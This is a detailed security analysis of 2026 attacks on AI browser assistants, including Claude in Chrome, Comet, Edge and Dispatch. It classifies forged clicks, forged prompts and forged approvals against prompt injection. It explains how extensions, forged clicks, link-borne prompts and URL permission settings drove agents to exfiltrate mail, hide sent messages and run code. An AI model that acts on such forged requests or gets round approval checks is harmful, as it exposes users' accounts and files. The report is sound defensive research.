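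The attack requires a rogue extension, and the flaw adds the most risk when that extension has permission for claude.ai but not for Gmail. Chrome would stop such an extension from reading the user's mail, but a forged click would let it make Claude act in Gmail instead. An extension with permission to read every site gains little from going through Claude, because it can already read Gmail directly. IT-Branschen reports that the researchers also attributed the added risk to Claude's access to services where the user had already logged in. Security engineers would call this a confused deputy problem, because Claude used its real authority over the inbox on behalf of a program that had none.

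An extension that can start a task also can't necessarily see the results. The Gmail task had Claude unsubscribe from promotional mail, and the attacker could not add an instruction to send the messages anywhere. The Hacker News and TechRadar both describe how another extension could make Claude start reading, but not how that extension would collect what Claude had read. A script on claude.ai might be able to see the results if the same conversation also appeared on the site. Unless the extension has some way to get the results, Techlicious' *Claude for Chrome flaw lets rogue extension read Gmail* overstates the flaw by saying the user's data is handed over to it.

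The tasks that make changes would affect the user even if the attacker had no way to see the results, for example by adding unwanted meetings to a calendar or converting leads in Salesforce. An attacker restricted to the nine tasks would still have found it hard to do anything precise, because Anthropic's prompts determined what Claude looked for and what it did next. Malwarebytes describes much wider powers, including sending emails in the user's name and copying private code repositories, but those come from ClaudeBleed, which let the attacker write the prompt.

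The user's approval setting made the largest difference. Once a new user had finished the introduction, browser control was on by default, and a forged click loaded the Gmail task into the panel. In "Ask before acting", the default mode in July, the user then had to click an approval box before Claude could read any mail. Manifold had forged the click that started the task, but not this second click. In "Act without asking", the autonomous mode, the task ran without an approval box.

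Manifold, which discovered the flaw, rated it 7.7 ("High") for users in the default mode and 9.6 ("Critical") for users in autonomous mode on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an industry scale from 0 to 10. The scores are Manifold's own estimates of how bad a successful attack would be. They don't measure how many people had a suitable rogue extension installed or show whether anyone used the method against a real victim.

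The approval box was a real barrier, but it relied on the user remembering that she hadn't asked for the task. It would have asked her to approve an ordinary task from a familiar product, in wording that Anthropic had written. If she had been exploring the buttons on claude.ai a moment earlier, she might easily have assumed that she had requested it. This supports the score of 7.7, which may look high for an attack that the user could stop by refusing.

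In July, The Hacker News told users to turn off "Act without asking" and to review any extension that could read or change data on claude.ai. Turning off the setting restored the approval box but did not stop the forged click from working, while removing a rogue extension took away the attacker's way in. Malwarebytes also suggested disabling Claude in Chrome on computers used for sensitive email or business accounts until Anthropic released a more complete fix.

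### A permission mode read from a web address

Manifold's second finding concerned the approval step. Claude's side panel is a kind of web page, with an address that only the browser uses. If that address contained a certain setting, the panel opened in a mode that skipped every permission check, without the user having to click anything or confirm the change. A red banner warned that Claude could now take most actions online, but it appeared only after the session had started.

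The setting was meant for scheduled tasks, which Claude in Chrome can run when no one is there to click "allow". According to TechRadar, Manifold found that only this feature was supposed to build an address with the setting in it. The panel did not check what had built the address. It treated the setting as proof that the user had agreed to unattended work, although nothing in the address showed that she had.

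An outsider could not exploit this flaw alone, because building and opening such an address required the extension's own privileges, which neither a website nor another extension had. An attacker would first have needed a second flaw, and The Hacker News lists three possibilities: a part of the extension that accepted addresses from outside, a mistake in the code that built the panel's address, or a way to run hostile code on the extension's options page. With any of these, an attacker might have combined the two findings, using the forged click to start the Gmail task and the address to remove the approval box. This would have left users in "Ask before acting" mode as exposed as other users.

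Techlicious described this combination as already working and told readers that an extension could read their mail "without you clicking anything or approving a single prompt". In version 1.0.80, that was true only for people who had chosen autonomous mode themselves. For everyone else, the attack would have required an additional flaw that nobody had reported.

Manifold wanted Anthropic to remove the weakness before such a flaw turned up. According to Antipov, it recommended that the panel always open in the mode that asks for permission and change modes only after a real click inside its own interface. It also recommended that scheduled tasks receive their extra permissions through an internal message whose sender is checked. Unattended tasks could then still run, but an address alone could no longer turn off the permission requests.

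The importance of this second finding depends on how much one trusts the rest of the extension. Anthropic could fairly point out that no attacker was able to set the mode, but the extension's recent record gives reason for doubt. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had patched a flaw that let any website silently insert prompts, and ClaudeBleed followed within months. The design is fragile because it stays safe only while no similar mistake occurs, even if nobody can exploit it yet.

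### From the first report to version 1.0.80

Manifold tested version 1.0.72 and reported both findings on 21 May 2026 through Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outside researchers for reporting flaws. Anthropic acknowledged the reports the next day and then closed both, for different reasons.

Anthropic closed the forged-click report, saying that the underlying weakness was already covered by the earlier ClaudeBleed report, which "remains open pending a complete fix". This is a normal way to handle a duplicate, and the two flaws did have a common cause. In both, Claude in Chrome trusted an action on claude.ai without establishing who had taken it. Anthropic closed the second report as "informative", a category for findings that describe real behaviour but need no urgent repair. It argued that the extension set the mode only for tasks that the user had already told it to run unattended.

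By 9 June, Anthropic had marked the internal report that was supposed to cover the complete fix as resolved, but the code that accepted the forged click had not changed. Anthropic released eight more versions, from 1.0.73 to 1.0.80. Manifold tested version 1.0.80 on 7 July, the day it came out, and could still reproduce both findings. The click handler and the code that started the side panel were byte-for-byte identical to those in version 1.0.72.

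"Resolved" could mean that Anthropic thought the nine-task list had reduced the risk enough, or that it planned to address the rest another way. The Hacker News noted that nobody outside the company could tell which. Deciding that the list was enough would be defensible for users in the default mode, who still had an approval box, but harder to defend for those in autonomous mode, where Manifold had rated the flaw critical and the proposed fix was a single line.

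The Hacker News checked Manifold's account of the code by downloading version 1.0.80 from the Chrome Web Store, unpacking it and going through all 90 of its JavaScript files. It found that the click handler responded to any matching click without checking isTrusted, and that the side panel read the permission setting from its own address. This review confirmed that the check was missing from the version customers were using, but it couldn't show how often an attack would succeed. As of 14 July, Anthropic had issued no patch, security advisory or public response to the findings. Neither flaw had a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software vulnerability.

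### After July

It is unclear whether a later version fixed the forged-click flaw. When Anthropic made Claude in Chrome generally available on 26 August, its announcement described new training, scanning and action checks against prompt injection, but did not mention synthetic clicks, Manifold's reports or any change to the way claude.ai starts a task. Anthropic may have fixed the handler without announcing it.

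Later disclosures show that the wider problem continued, but not what happened to this particular button. In September, The Hacker News reported that one extension could hijack the AI features of five products, including Claude in Chrome. In November, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* reported that any extension able to control claude.ai could have used Dispatch, another Anthropic feature, to run code on the user's computer.

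The August release also changed what would happen if a forged click still worked. The newer side panel starts in "Automatically approve", and the action classifier would normally allow Claude to open Gmail because that matches a request to tidy up Gmail. Users who want the approval box that protected most people in July now have to choose "Manually approve".

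## Attacker's text that arrives as the user's request

Manifold's forged click is easy to classify because the attacker wrote none of the text that reached the model. In several other attacks from 2025 and 2026, the attacker wrote the whole prompt, as in prompt injection, but the assistant's software delivered it to the model as the user's request, as in unauthorised triggering. Two thought experiments help classify these mixed cases.

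### Two tests

The content test is whether the attack would have failed if the assistant's model never obeyed instructions it found in web pages, emails, files or tool results. The user test is whether the attack would have failed if the user channel accepted only requests and approvals that the real user made.

An attack is prompt injection if only a perfect model would have stopped it. The mailbox-hygiene email is an example, because the user's request was genuine and a perfect user channel would not have helped. An attack is unauthorised triggering if only a perfect user channel would have stopped it, as with Manifold's forged click. Some attacks need both weaknesses, so either remedy would stop them. For example, an attacker might email hostile instructions and then forge the click that makes Claude read them. If neither remedy would stop an attack, the attacker has exploited something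 else.

No company has such a model or such a channel, so the tests can show which part of a system failed but not how hard that part is to repair. The perfect model would also be less useful than a real one. It would have resisted BioShocking, but only by refusing the user's request to follow the puzzle's rules.

The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords* traces the BioShocking attack to the way web pages and the user's instructions reach the model as one stream of text. The software still labels each part of that stream, so it still makes sense to sort attacks by channel. An attacker whose text arrives in a web page has to overcome the label, while one whose text arrives as the user's request benefits from it.

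### Websites that send prompts as the user

The ShadowPrompt flaw let any website send Claude in Chrome a prompt as if the user had typed it. The victim only had to visit the attacker's page. The security firm Koi reported the flaw to Anthropic on 26 December 2025 and published it in March 2026.

The attack relied on two loose checks. The extension accepted a message containing a prompt, which Anthropic used in its demonstration for new users. The message was supposed to come from claude.ai, but the extension accepted it from any address ending in claude.ai. Arkose Labs, an outside supplier, hosted a CAPTCHA at one of those addresses to test whether visitors were human.

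An old version of the puzzle was still online. It accepted messages without checking which website sent them, and it treated their text as web code. An attacker's page could load the puzzle in an invisible frame and send it text that ran as a program, which is called cross-site scripting. The program then sent the extension a prompt from an approved address, and the side panel showed it as the user's request.

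ShadowPrompt's prompt reached the model through the user channel, not as part of a web page, so the attack would have succeeded even if the model ignored all instructions on web pages. Restricting the user channel to the real user would have stopped it. ShadowPrompt was therefore unauthorised triggering, even though the attacker wrote the whole prompt.

ShadowPrompt was much more powerful than Manifold's forged click because the attacker could write the prompt. Koi says possible uses include reading files in Google Drive, exporting chat histories and sending emails in the victim's name, and its demonstration obtained lasting access to a Gmail account. Koi reports that the attack needed no click or permission prompt. It does not state which approval mode the extension was in, so it is unclear how much the approval step would have protected a more cautious user.

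Anthropic confirmed the report within a day and released a fix on 15 January 2026 that made the extension accept such messages only from the exact address of claude.ai. It closed the report on 27 January but reopened it two days later because the faulty puzzle still endangered people with older versions of the extension. Arkose Labs repaired the puzzle on 19 February. Koi advises users to have version 1.0.41 or later and gives no CVE number for the flaw.

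Neither repair changed the model, which is consistent with the verdict. In April, ClaudeBleed bypassed Anthropic's repair, an address check, from an extension running on claude.ai itself.

Lee, Keum and colleagues found a related weakness in other assistants. Their paper, *Site Isolation is Dead* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026), covers two open-source browsers, BrowserOS and Vibe, and seven extensions, including Sider, which has six million users. Modern browsers display different sites in separate processes, so an attacker who takes over one site's process can't reach the others. The assistants follow the same principle: a protected background process handles the user's prompts and talks to the model, while other processes display web pages.

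In the attack, a hostile page uses a memory bug in the browser to take control of the process that displays it. In an ordinary browser, the attacker would need a second, much rarer bug to reach other sites. But if an assistant is installed, the captured process can send the assistant's background process the kind of message the task panel sends when the user types a request. The background process passes the text to the model without checking where it came from.

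Lee and colleagues call this a "malicious prompt injection" attack. As they describe it, the forged message arrives in the user channel because it imitates the panel where the user types, although the name suggests hostile text on a page. They identify the root cause as "the lack of authenticity verification for user prompts". By the two tests, this attack is also unauthorised triggering.

The attack worked on eight of the nine products. The exception, WebPilot, only reads and summarises particular pages, so a forged request could make it do little. In the other products, the damage also depended on what the assistant could do for its real user. In BrowserOS, a forged request made the assistant retrieve the abstract of an unpublished paper from a test copy of a conference website and send it to the attackers' server. In Nanobrowser, the researchers stole the user's chat history, then had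 the assistant write and send a convincing phishing email based on it.

This attack is harder than ShadowPrompt because it needs a memory bug. Lee and colleagues demonstrated it on an older version of Chromium, the open-source browser Chrome is built on, using flaws that were already public. They argue that new flaws appear often enough to matter. Between January 2023 and December 2025, Chrome averaged about six publicly listed memory bugs a month, and at least once every two months a listed flaw let an attacker run code in a page's process. People who install updates promptly would be exposed for less time.

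Lee and colleagues also propose a different defence for each kind of attack, which supports separating them. To stop forged prompts, they recommend that the background process check the sender of each new task and accept tasks only from the task panel. The browser attaches the sender's origin to the message, so a captured page process cannot change it. They add that this check does little against instructions hidden in web pages, because those reach the model during a task the user really requested.

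They built a separate guardrail against hidden instructions. It keeps web content away from the part of the assistant that plans the task, and a second model compares each proposed action with the plan and the user's prompt. In a test on 100 tasks, it cut the success rate of planted instructions from 89% to zero in BrowserOS and from 52% to zero in Nanobrowser. It also lowered BrowserOS's task completion rate from 20% to 14%, while Nanobrowser's barely changed. Like Anthropic's action classifier, the guardrail relies on the user's prompt being genuine.

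Forged prompts also got the assistant to carry out five or six steps in a row. Planted instructions worked when they asked for a single action, such as opening a web address, but failed whenever the researchers tried a series of steps. A likely reason is that a planted instruction has to pull the assistant away from its task, while the assistant treats a forged prompt as its task.

After Lee and colleagues reported their findings, BrowserOS changed its task panel to send prompts to a small server on the user's computer. They credit BrowserOS with addressing the issues they reported, but confirmed that an attacker's web page could send forged prompts to the new server. This version of the attack needs no memory bug, so the redesign removed the hardest step.

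### Extensions that take over the vendor's page

BragJack, which Forever Security published in September 2026, used a single browser extension to reach the assistants of five products. The extension worked through the trusted vendor's page from which each assistant takes commands. It needed two common permissions, one to change web pages and one to change the browser's network traffic. According to The Hacker News, these let it insert its own code into the trusted page and issue commands as if it were the vendor.

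The Chrome version, called GlicJack, came first. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported it to Google in October 2025, and Gal Weizman of Forever Security described it publicly the following March. Chrome lets extensions change Google's Gemini site in an ordinary tab, which gives them no special powers. When the same site loads in the Gemini panel, Chrome gives it much greater powers, including access to local files, the camera and the microphone. The flaw let extensions change the site in the panel too.

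The results varied by product, as The Hacker News reports from Forever Security's own list.

| Product | Could the attacker direct the AI agent? | Other access | CVE and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live in Chrome | No | Local files, camera, microphone, screenshots, browser profile | CVE-2026-0628, fixed in version 143.0.7499.192 (January 2026) |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Local files, screenshots, browser profile, browsing history | No CVE |
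| Microsoft Edge | Yes | None listed | CVE-2026-55945, fixed in version 150.0.4078.48 (July 2026) |
| Opera Neon | Yes | None listed | No CVE |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | None listed | No CVE |

In Chrome, the attacker's code used the panel's powers directly, without giving the AI agent a task. According to Unit 42, the user had to open Gemini first, although Forever Security lists all five attacks as working without clicks. Neither a model that ignored hostile content nor a channel that verified the user's requests would have stopped GlicJack, because there was no request. It was a privilege escalation, in which a program gains powers that the browser should have denied it, and the fix was to protect the panel from extensions.

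In the other four products, the extension could direct the agent. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, calls the technique "Prompt Forcing" and contrasts it with classic prompt injection because the extension supplies the agent's complete instructions. In one demonstration, the agent summarised the user's emails and sent the summary out. The content test gives the same result as for ShadowPrompt, because the model would have had no hostile web page to ignore.

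The attack passes the user test only if the user channel checks more than the page's address. A perfect channel would reject the extension's prompt, but an address check, such as Anthropic's January repair for ShadowPrompt, would not be enough because the attacker's code runs inside the right page. Comet is also a mixed case. The extension abused the user channel when it gave Comet's agent a task, but an attacker who uses the browser's access to files directly, as in GlicJack, does not need to imitate the user.

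These were demonstrations, and all of them required the hostile extension to be running already. Forever Security is the only source for the findings on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. Trent reports patches from Google and Microsoft but mentions only bounty payments from the other vendors. Google and Perplexity each paid $7,000, Microsoft $5,000, Opera $900 and Anthropic $600. Companies set their own bounties, so the amounts are a poor measure of the flaws' relative danger.

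### Real clicks that start someone else's task

In some attacks the user really does click, but not in order to ask for what the assistant then does.

Some assistants accept a prompt contained in a link's address, much as a link to a search engine can contain search terms. This is useful for sharing prompts, but it also lets an attacker write one and send it to a victim. LayerX demonstrated such an attack on Perplexity's Comet browser in October 2025 and named it CometJacking. The link contained instructions for Comet's assistant to collect information from the user's connected services, such as email and calendar, and send it to the attacker. The Next Web later described the attack as a single click that could hijack the browser and quietly steal data. Perplexity told LayerX that it saw no security impact.

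The security firm Varonis described a similar attack on Microsoft's Copilot, called Reprompt, in January 2026. When the victim clicked a link, Copilot opened in their logged-in session and immediately ran the attacker's prompt. That prompt made Copilot contact the attacker's server, which replied with further instructions. Microsoft had patched the flaw by the time Varonis published it.

The prompt in the link reached the model as the user's message, so a model that ignored instructions in content would still have acted on it. A strict user channel would have stopped the attack, because the victim chose to open a link, not to ask Copilot for anything. The software would have needed to show her the prompt and wait for her to send it. Checking that the click was real would not have been enough, because she did click the link.

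This verdict depends on how the vendor chose to treat text from the link. If Copilot had labelled it as untrusted content, a well-trained model might have refused to follow it, and the attack would have been an ordinary prompt injection attempt. Reprompt's later instructions were ordinary prompt injection, because Copilot fetched them from a server while carrying out the first prompt. A perfect model would have ignored those later instructions, but the first prompt could have done damage by itself.

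In clickjacking, an older trick, an attacker's page hides a button from another site beneath something the user wants to click. Suppose a page could hide claude.ai's Gmail button under a "play video" button. A user who clicked to watch the video would start the Gmail task instead. Because the user really did click, the browser would set the click's isTrusted flag to true.

The content test fails here because no text deceives the model. The user test also fails if the channel checks only that the real user acted. Yet she did not ask for the task, and this differs from pressing the wrong button by mistake because the attacker hid what she was pressing. Clickjacking can therefore cause unauthorised triggering without a forged user action. Websites normally prevent it by telling browsers not to display their pages inside other sites, where an attacker could hide their buttons.

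An attacker can also impersonate the assistant to the user. TechRadar's *OpenAI's shiny new Atlas browser might have some serious security shortcomings* describes malicious extensions that display a convincing copy of an assistant's sidebar. A user who types a genuine request into the fake sidebar may give away secrets. Neither test applies, since the real assistant may never receive anything.

The table gives the answers for all these cases.

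| Attack | Stopped by a model that ignores instructions in content? | Stopped by a user channel that admits only the real user? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox-hygiene email | Yes | No | Prompt injection |
| BioShocking | Yes, but it would also refuse the game | No | Prompt injection |
| Manifold's forged click | No | Yes | Unauthorised triggering |
| ShadowPrompt | No | Yes | Unauthorised triggering with the attacker's text |
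| Forged task-panel messages (Lee and colleagues) | No | Yes | Unauthorised triggering with the attacker's text |
| BragJack, when it directs the agent | No | Yes, if code in the vendor's page cannot pass as the user | Unauthorised triggering with the attacker's text |
| GlicJack | No | No | Privilege escalation |
| CometJacking | No | Yes, if opening a link does not count as sending its prompt | Unauthorised triggering with the attacker's text |
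| Reprompt | Only the later instructions | Yes, on the same condition | Unauthorised triggering, followed by prompt injection |
| Clickjacking | No | No, because the click is real | Unauthorised triggering through a deceived user |

### The confused deputy and the forged request

These problems existed in software long before language models. The programmer Norm Hardy coined the term "confused deputy" in a 1988 article. His example was a compiler on a commercial computer that many customers shared. A compiler is a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. This one had permission to write in a protected directory, where it recorded usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing records.

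Customers could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output, and one of them gave it the name of the billing file. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the file. The compiler had authority from both its owner and its customer, and no way to keep track of which it was using. Hardy proposed that the customer hand over permission to write to a file together with the file's name. The compiler would then have used the customer's permission, which did not cover the billing file.

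Browser assistants are in much the same position. They hold the user's logins and take requests that carry no authority of their own. Lee and colleagues call the assistants they attacked confused deputies, and LayerX used the term for ClaudeBleed. But David C of the National Cyber Security Centre applied the same idea to prompt injection, where the model itself mistakes text on a web page for instructions from its user. The term is accurate for both attacks, so it doesn't help tell them apart. Hardy's compiler doesn't help either, because nobody impersonated its customer.

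Cross-site request forgery is a closer match for unauthorised triggering. Suppose a user logs in to her bank and then opens another site, whose page makes her browser send the bank a request to transfer money. The browser attaches her login cookie, as it does with any request to the bank, so the bank receives what looks like a normal instruction from a logged-in customer, even though she did not give it.

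Web developers have good defences against this. A bank can put a secret value in its own forms and reject any request without it. This works because the same-origin policy stops other sites from reading the value. The bank can also check the origin the browser reports for the request. Browsers can also withhold login cookies from requests that another site starts.

The redesigned BrowserOS is almost a textbook case, because a web page sends a request to a program that acts with the user's logins. ShadowPrompt resembles one too, although the attacker first had to run code at an approved address. The standard defences would be much weaker against BragJack, because code inside the vendor's page can read a secret value on that page and send messages with the right origin.

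An assistant can also make a forged request more harmful. In the bank example, the same-origin policy usually stops the attacking site from reading the bank's reply, so the attacker can change things but not see them. But an attacker who forges a whole prompt can include an instruction to send the results somewhere, as Lee and colleagues did with the conference paper. Anthropic's list of nine fixed tasks removed that option.

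### What each label leads a defender to fix

Manifold classified its forged click as indirect prompt injection, using the Top 10 risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a software-security non-profit. According to The Hacker News, this is because the click makes the extension load one of its nine prompts. Manifold put the risk of tasks running silently under another entry, "excessive agency", which covers systems with more power or independence than they need.

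The prompt injection label has some merit, because an attacker makes the model receive a prompt the user did not ask for. OWASP's list also has no entry for requests with a forged sender, so anyone who has to pick one of its ten entries might reasonably pick prompt injection.

But OWASP's definition of indirect prompt injection doesn't fit Manifold's attack well. It covers input from external sources, such as websites or files, that changes the model's behaviour in unintended ways. In Manifold's attack, the text came from inside the extension and the model behaved as Anthropic intended. ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, similarly defines prompt injection as crafting malicious prompts that make a model act in unintended ways, but Manifold's attacker didn't craft a prompt.

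ShadowPrompt is harder to exclude under these definitions because its attacker did write a prompt. It could count as direct injection by someone posing as the user. However, such a prompt need not make the model misbehave. A real user might ask, "Summarise my latest emails and send the summary to this address", and a model that does it is working normally. The request is malicious because of who sent it, and neither definition mentions the sender's identity.

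The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, separates these problems more clearly. CWE-1427 covers software that builds prompts from outside data in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing that data from the developer's instructions. CWE-346 covers a failure to verify where a message came from, which describes ShadowPrompt well. CWE-352, the entry for cross-site request forgery, covers a failure to verify that the user intended a request. The forged click is close to this, although it did not come from another site.

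The official records for the two BragJack flaws with CVE numbers do not use the term prompt injection, and they are inconsistent with each other. *CVE-2026-0628 Detail*, from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes GlicJack as a policy enforcement failure that let an extension insert code into a privileged page. GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database, lists it under CWE-862, "Missing Authorization". Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-0628* (2026) explains that this means the product fails to check whether someone may perform an action. A developer who read that entry would correctly look for the missing check.

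The Edge record is less helpful. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55945* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw as a race condition, an error in the timing of operations that share a resource. Microsoft titles its own advisory "Information Disclosure Vulnerability". Both labels may be correct, since one describes a programming error and the other a consequence, but a security team would not learn from either that an extension could direct the browser's AI agent. The flaw is also easier to overlook because its severity score is 4.2, compared with 8.8 for GlicJack.

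*Copilot Chat (Microsoft Edge) Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), from stack.watch, lists a different Edge flaw, CVE-2026-33111, under another familiar label, command injection. This label means that the software failed to neutralise special elements in outside input before using it in a command. Neutralising them works for databases, where certain characters have a special meaning. It is hard to apply to a prompt in plain English, which has no such characters, and it would be useless against a forged request that contains only ordinary words. The entry does not specify what an attacker injected, so the two tests cannot classify the flaw.

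People who understand a flaw can recommend the right repair even if they mislabel it. Manifold used the label "prompt injection" but proposed rejecting synthetic clicks, which would do nothing about hostile text. IANS's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome Extension Allows Threat Actors to Hijack AI Agents* (2026) likewise discusses ClaudeBleed as the injection of malicious instructions. It recommends setting strict trust boundaries, giving the assistant as few privileges as possible and monitoring its behaviour, most of which would also help against a forged request.

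The label matters more to people who know little else about an attack. If a developer receives a report marked "prompt injection", the obvious responses are to train the model further, scan more content or add a check on its actions. If the report is marked "missing authorization" or "request forgery", the obvious place to look is the code that receives the request. A company choosing an assistant could also be misled if it asks the vendor only about prompt injection. Even a prompt injection success rate close to zero would not show that the assistant was safe from attacks like ShadowPrompt.

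## Forged approvals

If a forged request starts a task, the user can still refuse it when the assistant asks for approval before acting. In July 2026, that approval step was the main thing that kept Manifold's forged click from reaching most users' mail. But an attacker who can forge a request can sometimes forge the approval too. In 2026, the security firms LayerX and Forever Security each demonstrated a browser extension that gave Claude permission in the user's place.

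### What an approval has to prove

Suppose an assistant has drafted an email to a supplier, with an invoice attached, and asks the user whether to send it. She clicks "Allow". The click is useful only if it proves that this user is allowing this particular action now. A program running in her browser can't give permission for her. Permission she gave last month for a different invoice doesn't cover today's. Permission to send this email to the supplier doesn't let the assistant send the attachment to anyone else.

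One of the three ways an approval can fail is that someone other than the user gives it. If a script can press the "Allow" button, the software records a permission the user never gave, possibly for a request she never saw. This is a forged user action, like a forged click that starts a task, but it also bypasses the check that might have caught the forged click.

An approval can also fail because nothing ties it to a specific action. The user does say yes, but the assistant applies her answer to something else. This can happen if the assistant treats "yes" as permission for whatever it does next, or if its question described the action wrongly. Some products deliberately make approvals less specific. For example, a user of Claude in Chrome can allow everything on a website so that she is interrupted less often.

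Finally, an attacker does not need to forge an approval if the user has chosen an autonomous mode, because the assistant does not ask for one. Her choice of that mode replaces all her later answers, including those about tasks she never requested. The damage depends partly on how much the setting covers. On 16 September 2026, Anthropic began merging ordinary chat with Cowork. *Cowork and chat become one Claude* (Vonk, 2026) reports that users of the merged version choose automatic or manual permissions for each conversation, with manual as the default. Someone who chooses automatic for one long job should therefore still be asked for approval in the next conversation.

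The security of an approval also depends on whether the model or software outside it checks the answer. A button can block an action until someone presses it, regardless of the model's output. If the assistant asks for approval in the conversation instead, the model has to judge whether the reply grants permission, and anyone who can write in the conversation can reply.

### ClaudeBleed

LayerX reported ClaudeBleed to Anthropic on 27 April 2026. It affected version 1.0.69 of Claude in Chrome, which Anthropic had released five days earlier.

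The Claude extension for Chrome assumed that messages from claude.ai came from Anthropic's own code, although any script running in a claude.ai page could send them. SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in Claude Extension for Chrome Exposes AI Agent to Takeover* summarises the mistake as trusting a command's origin rather than the context in which it ran.

LayerX exploited this with a small extension that declared no special permissions. The extension listed claude.ai as a site for its content script, which ran in the same JavaScript environment as Anthropic's code. The script then sent Claude in Chrome a prompt in the type of message Anthropic used to onboard new users. ShadowPrompt had abused the same feature, and Anthropic's January address check still let code on claude.ai use it.

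In the demonstrations, Claude shared a file from Google Drive with an outsider, sent an email on the attacker's behalf and took source code from a private GitHub repository. It also summarised the user's last five emails, sent the summary to an outside address and deleted the sent message to hide what had happened.

Claude asked for the user's confirmation before sensitive actions such as sending email. But the extension could already write to Claude as the user, so it could also give that confirmation. LayerX found that Claude could accept a general expression of agreement even when it had asked for something specific. The firm concluded that confirmation depended on the state of the conversation rather than the user's intent, and that approvals were not tied to particular actions.

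The approval did not name the file or its recipient, and it did not come from the user. Fixing only one of these problems would not have been enough. Even if Claude had required an answer that named both the file and the recipient, the extension could have supplied them, because it had written the request. Tying an approval to a specific action protects against an attacker who wants to reuse a user's real "yes", but it does little against one who can write a new approval.

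The attack had limits. The extension could not read Claude's side panel, so the researchers had to judge their success from effects outside the panel, such as an email Claude had sent or a file it had shared. Claude also consistently refused some actions, including sharing an organisation's files with people outside it.

LayerX reports that it got past Claude's restrictions by altering web pages so that Claude misunderstood what an action would do. This part of the attack seems less important than the rest, because it appears to need code running on the page, and an extension with that access could usually press the page's buttons itself. But it shows another problem with approvals. If the assistant has misunderstood a button, its question to the user will describe the wrong action, and even a user who reads the question carefully may allow something she would have refused.

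LayerX published demonstrations but no success rates, so it is unclear how reliably an attacker could have repeated them. The demonstrations do show that the attack could work without any action by the user.

### The fix of 6 May

Anthropic replied on 28 April that the report duplicated an earlier one. It said it had already written a fix, which would remove the code that received these messages and would ship in a coming release.

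Version 1.0.70 followed on 6 May. According to LayerX, it still contained the code that received the messages, but Anthropic now required the user's approval in the side panel before Claude could go to a website, act on a page or summarise its contents.

The real improvement was that Claude asked for approval in the side panel, which belongs to Claude in Chrome and runs separately from web pages. A content script from another extension can't press the panel's buttons, and LayerX accepts that an extension like its own could not directly approve anything there. An attacker could still send a forged prompt but could no longer approve the action it requested. CyberScoop reports that the new approvals made the flaw harder to exploit, although LayerX's researcher, Gispan, could still take over Claude in some scenarios.

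In one of those scenarios, the user had chosen "Act without asking". The new approval step did not apply in that mode, so the original attack still worked. LayerX says it could also detect whether the mode was on and when Claude was active, which would let an attacker wait for a suitable moment.

The other scenario was more serious because it affected people who had kept the default setting, "Ask before acting". A malicious extension could abuse the way the side panel started up to create a second panel that behaved as if the user had chosen the autonomous mode. The user's setting stayed the same but no longer protected her. LayerX published a video of an attack on version 1.0.70 that showed Claude opening a Google Drive file named "Top Secret" and sharing it with an outsider.

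Anthropic may have closed this second route by the time Manifold tested version 1.0.72 later in May. Manifold then knew of no way for another extension to set the permission mode in the panel's web address without exploiting another flaw.

LayerX argues that Anthropic added an approval step without fixing the underlying problem, which was that the extension did not check who was sending it messages. It recommended authenticating senders and tying each approval to a single action so that it could not be reused. The firm is right about the cause. With the approval step alone, a user would still be asked about tasks she had not requested, and she could approve one with an absent-minded click. The list of nine fixed tasks, which Anthropic also added in May, did not identify the sender either.

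Approvals would still be necessary even with sender checks. A hostile email can mislead Claude during a task the user did request, and an approval step gives her a chance to stop it. Anthropic therefore needed the 6 May fix anyway, but the fix did not correct the original mistake.

### Approval buttons on claude.ai

On 14 May, eight days after that fix, Forever Security reported a flaw in Dispatch, another Anthropic product, released in March 2026. Dispatch lets a user message Claude from her phone and have it work on her desktop computer, using the files, programs and connected services there. According to Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork*, the computer must be awake with the Claude Desktop app open. Claude keeps one continuous conversation across both devices and hands programming work to Claude Code and other work to Cowork.

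When a task needs permission, for example to run a command, Dispatch forwards the request to the user. According to Anthropic, if she does not answer within ten minutes, Dispatch denies the request and continues without that action. Some tools can require approval every time, even if the user has chosen to always allow them.

These rules treat a user's silence as a refusal and do not always apply an old approval to a new action. That is sensible for a user who is often away from her computer, but they depend on any answer coming from her.

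Weizman, who found the flaw, discovered that Dispatch worked from an ordinary logged-in session on claude.ai as well as from the phone and desktop apps. The website did not show a link to the feature, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026). An extension that could run scripts on claude.ai could open Dispatch there and send Claude Desktop instructions as if the user had written them. The approval buttons appeared on the same page, so the extension could click those too.

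Forever Security tested this with the browser and Claude Desktop on one computer. A script on claude.ai sent Claude four prompts about installing a software package. Claude hesitated because the package was unfamiliar, but eventually agreed. The script was writing all the user messages, so Claude could not raise its doubts with the real user. When Claude's software asked for permission, the script clicked "Allow". The package then opened Calculator, a harmless program that security researchers often use to show that they can run code on a machine.

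The extension was allowed to control claude.ai, which could direct an agent on the computer. Weizman stresses that the extension never exceeded its browser permissions. The attack worked without a click from the user or a flaw in the browser.

In ClaudeBleed, LayerX's extension made Claude act in the user's web accounts, whereas Forever Security's test ran a program on the user's computer, which browsers normally prevent web pages and extensions from doing. The test did not steal files or install a backdoor, but according to The Hacker News, the researchers believe the same step could have done either, within whatever permissions Claude had.

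The attack would have worked only if the victim had Dispatch turned on, was signed in to both claude.ai and Claude Desktop, and had an extension that could run scripts on the site. The extension could be malicious from the start, but The Hacker News notes that an attacker could also compromise an update to a legitimate extension or exploit a security flaw in one. Dispatch was in limited beta, and Anthropic had closed it to new users by the end of October, which kept down the number of possible victims.

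### Where the user answers

The Dispatch test separates the three kinds of failure more clearly than ClaudeBleed does. The approval step was switched on, but it failed because a script gave the approval. The published accounts do not suggest that Claude misdescribed the action or reused an old answer.

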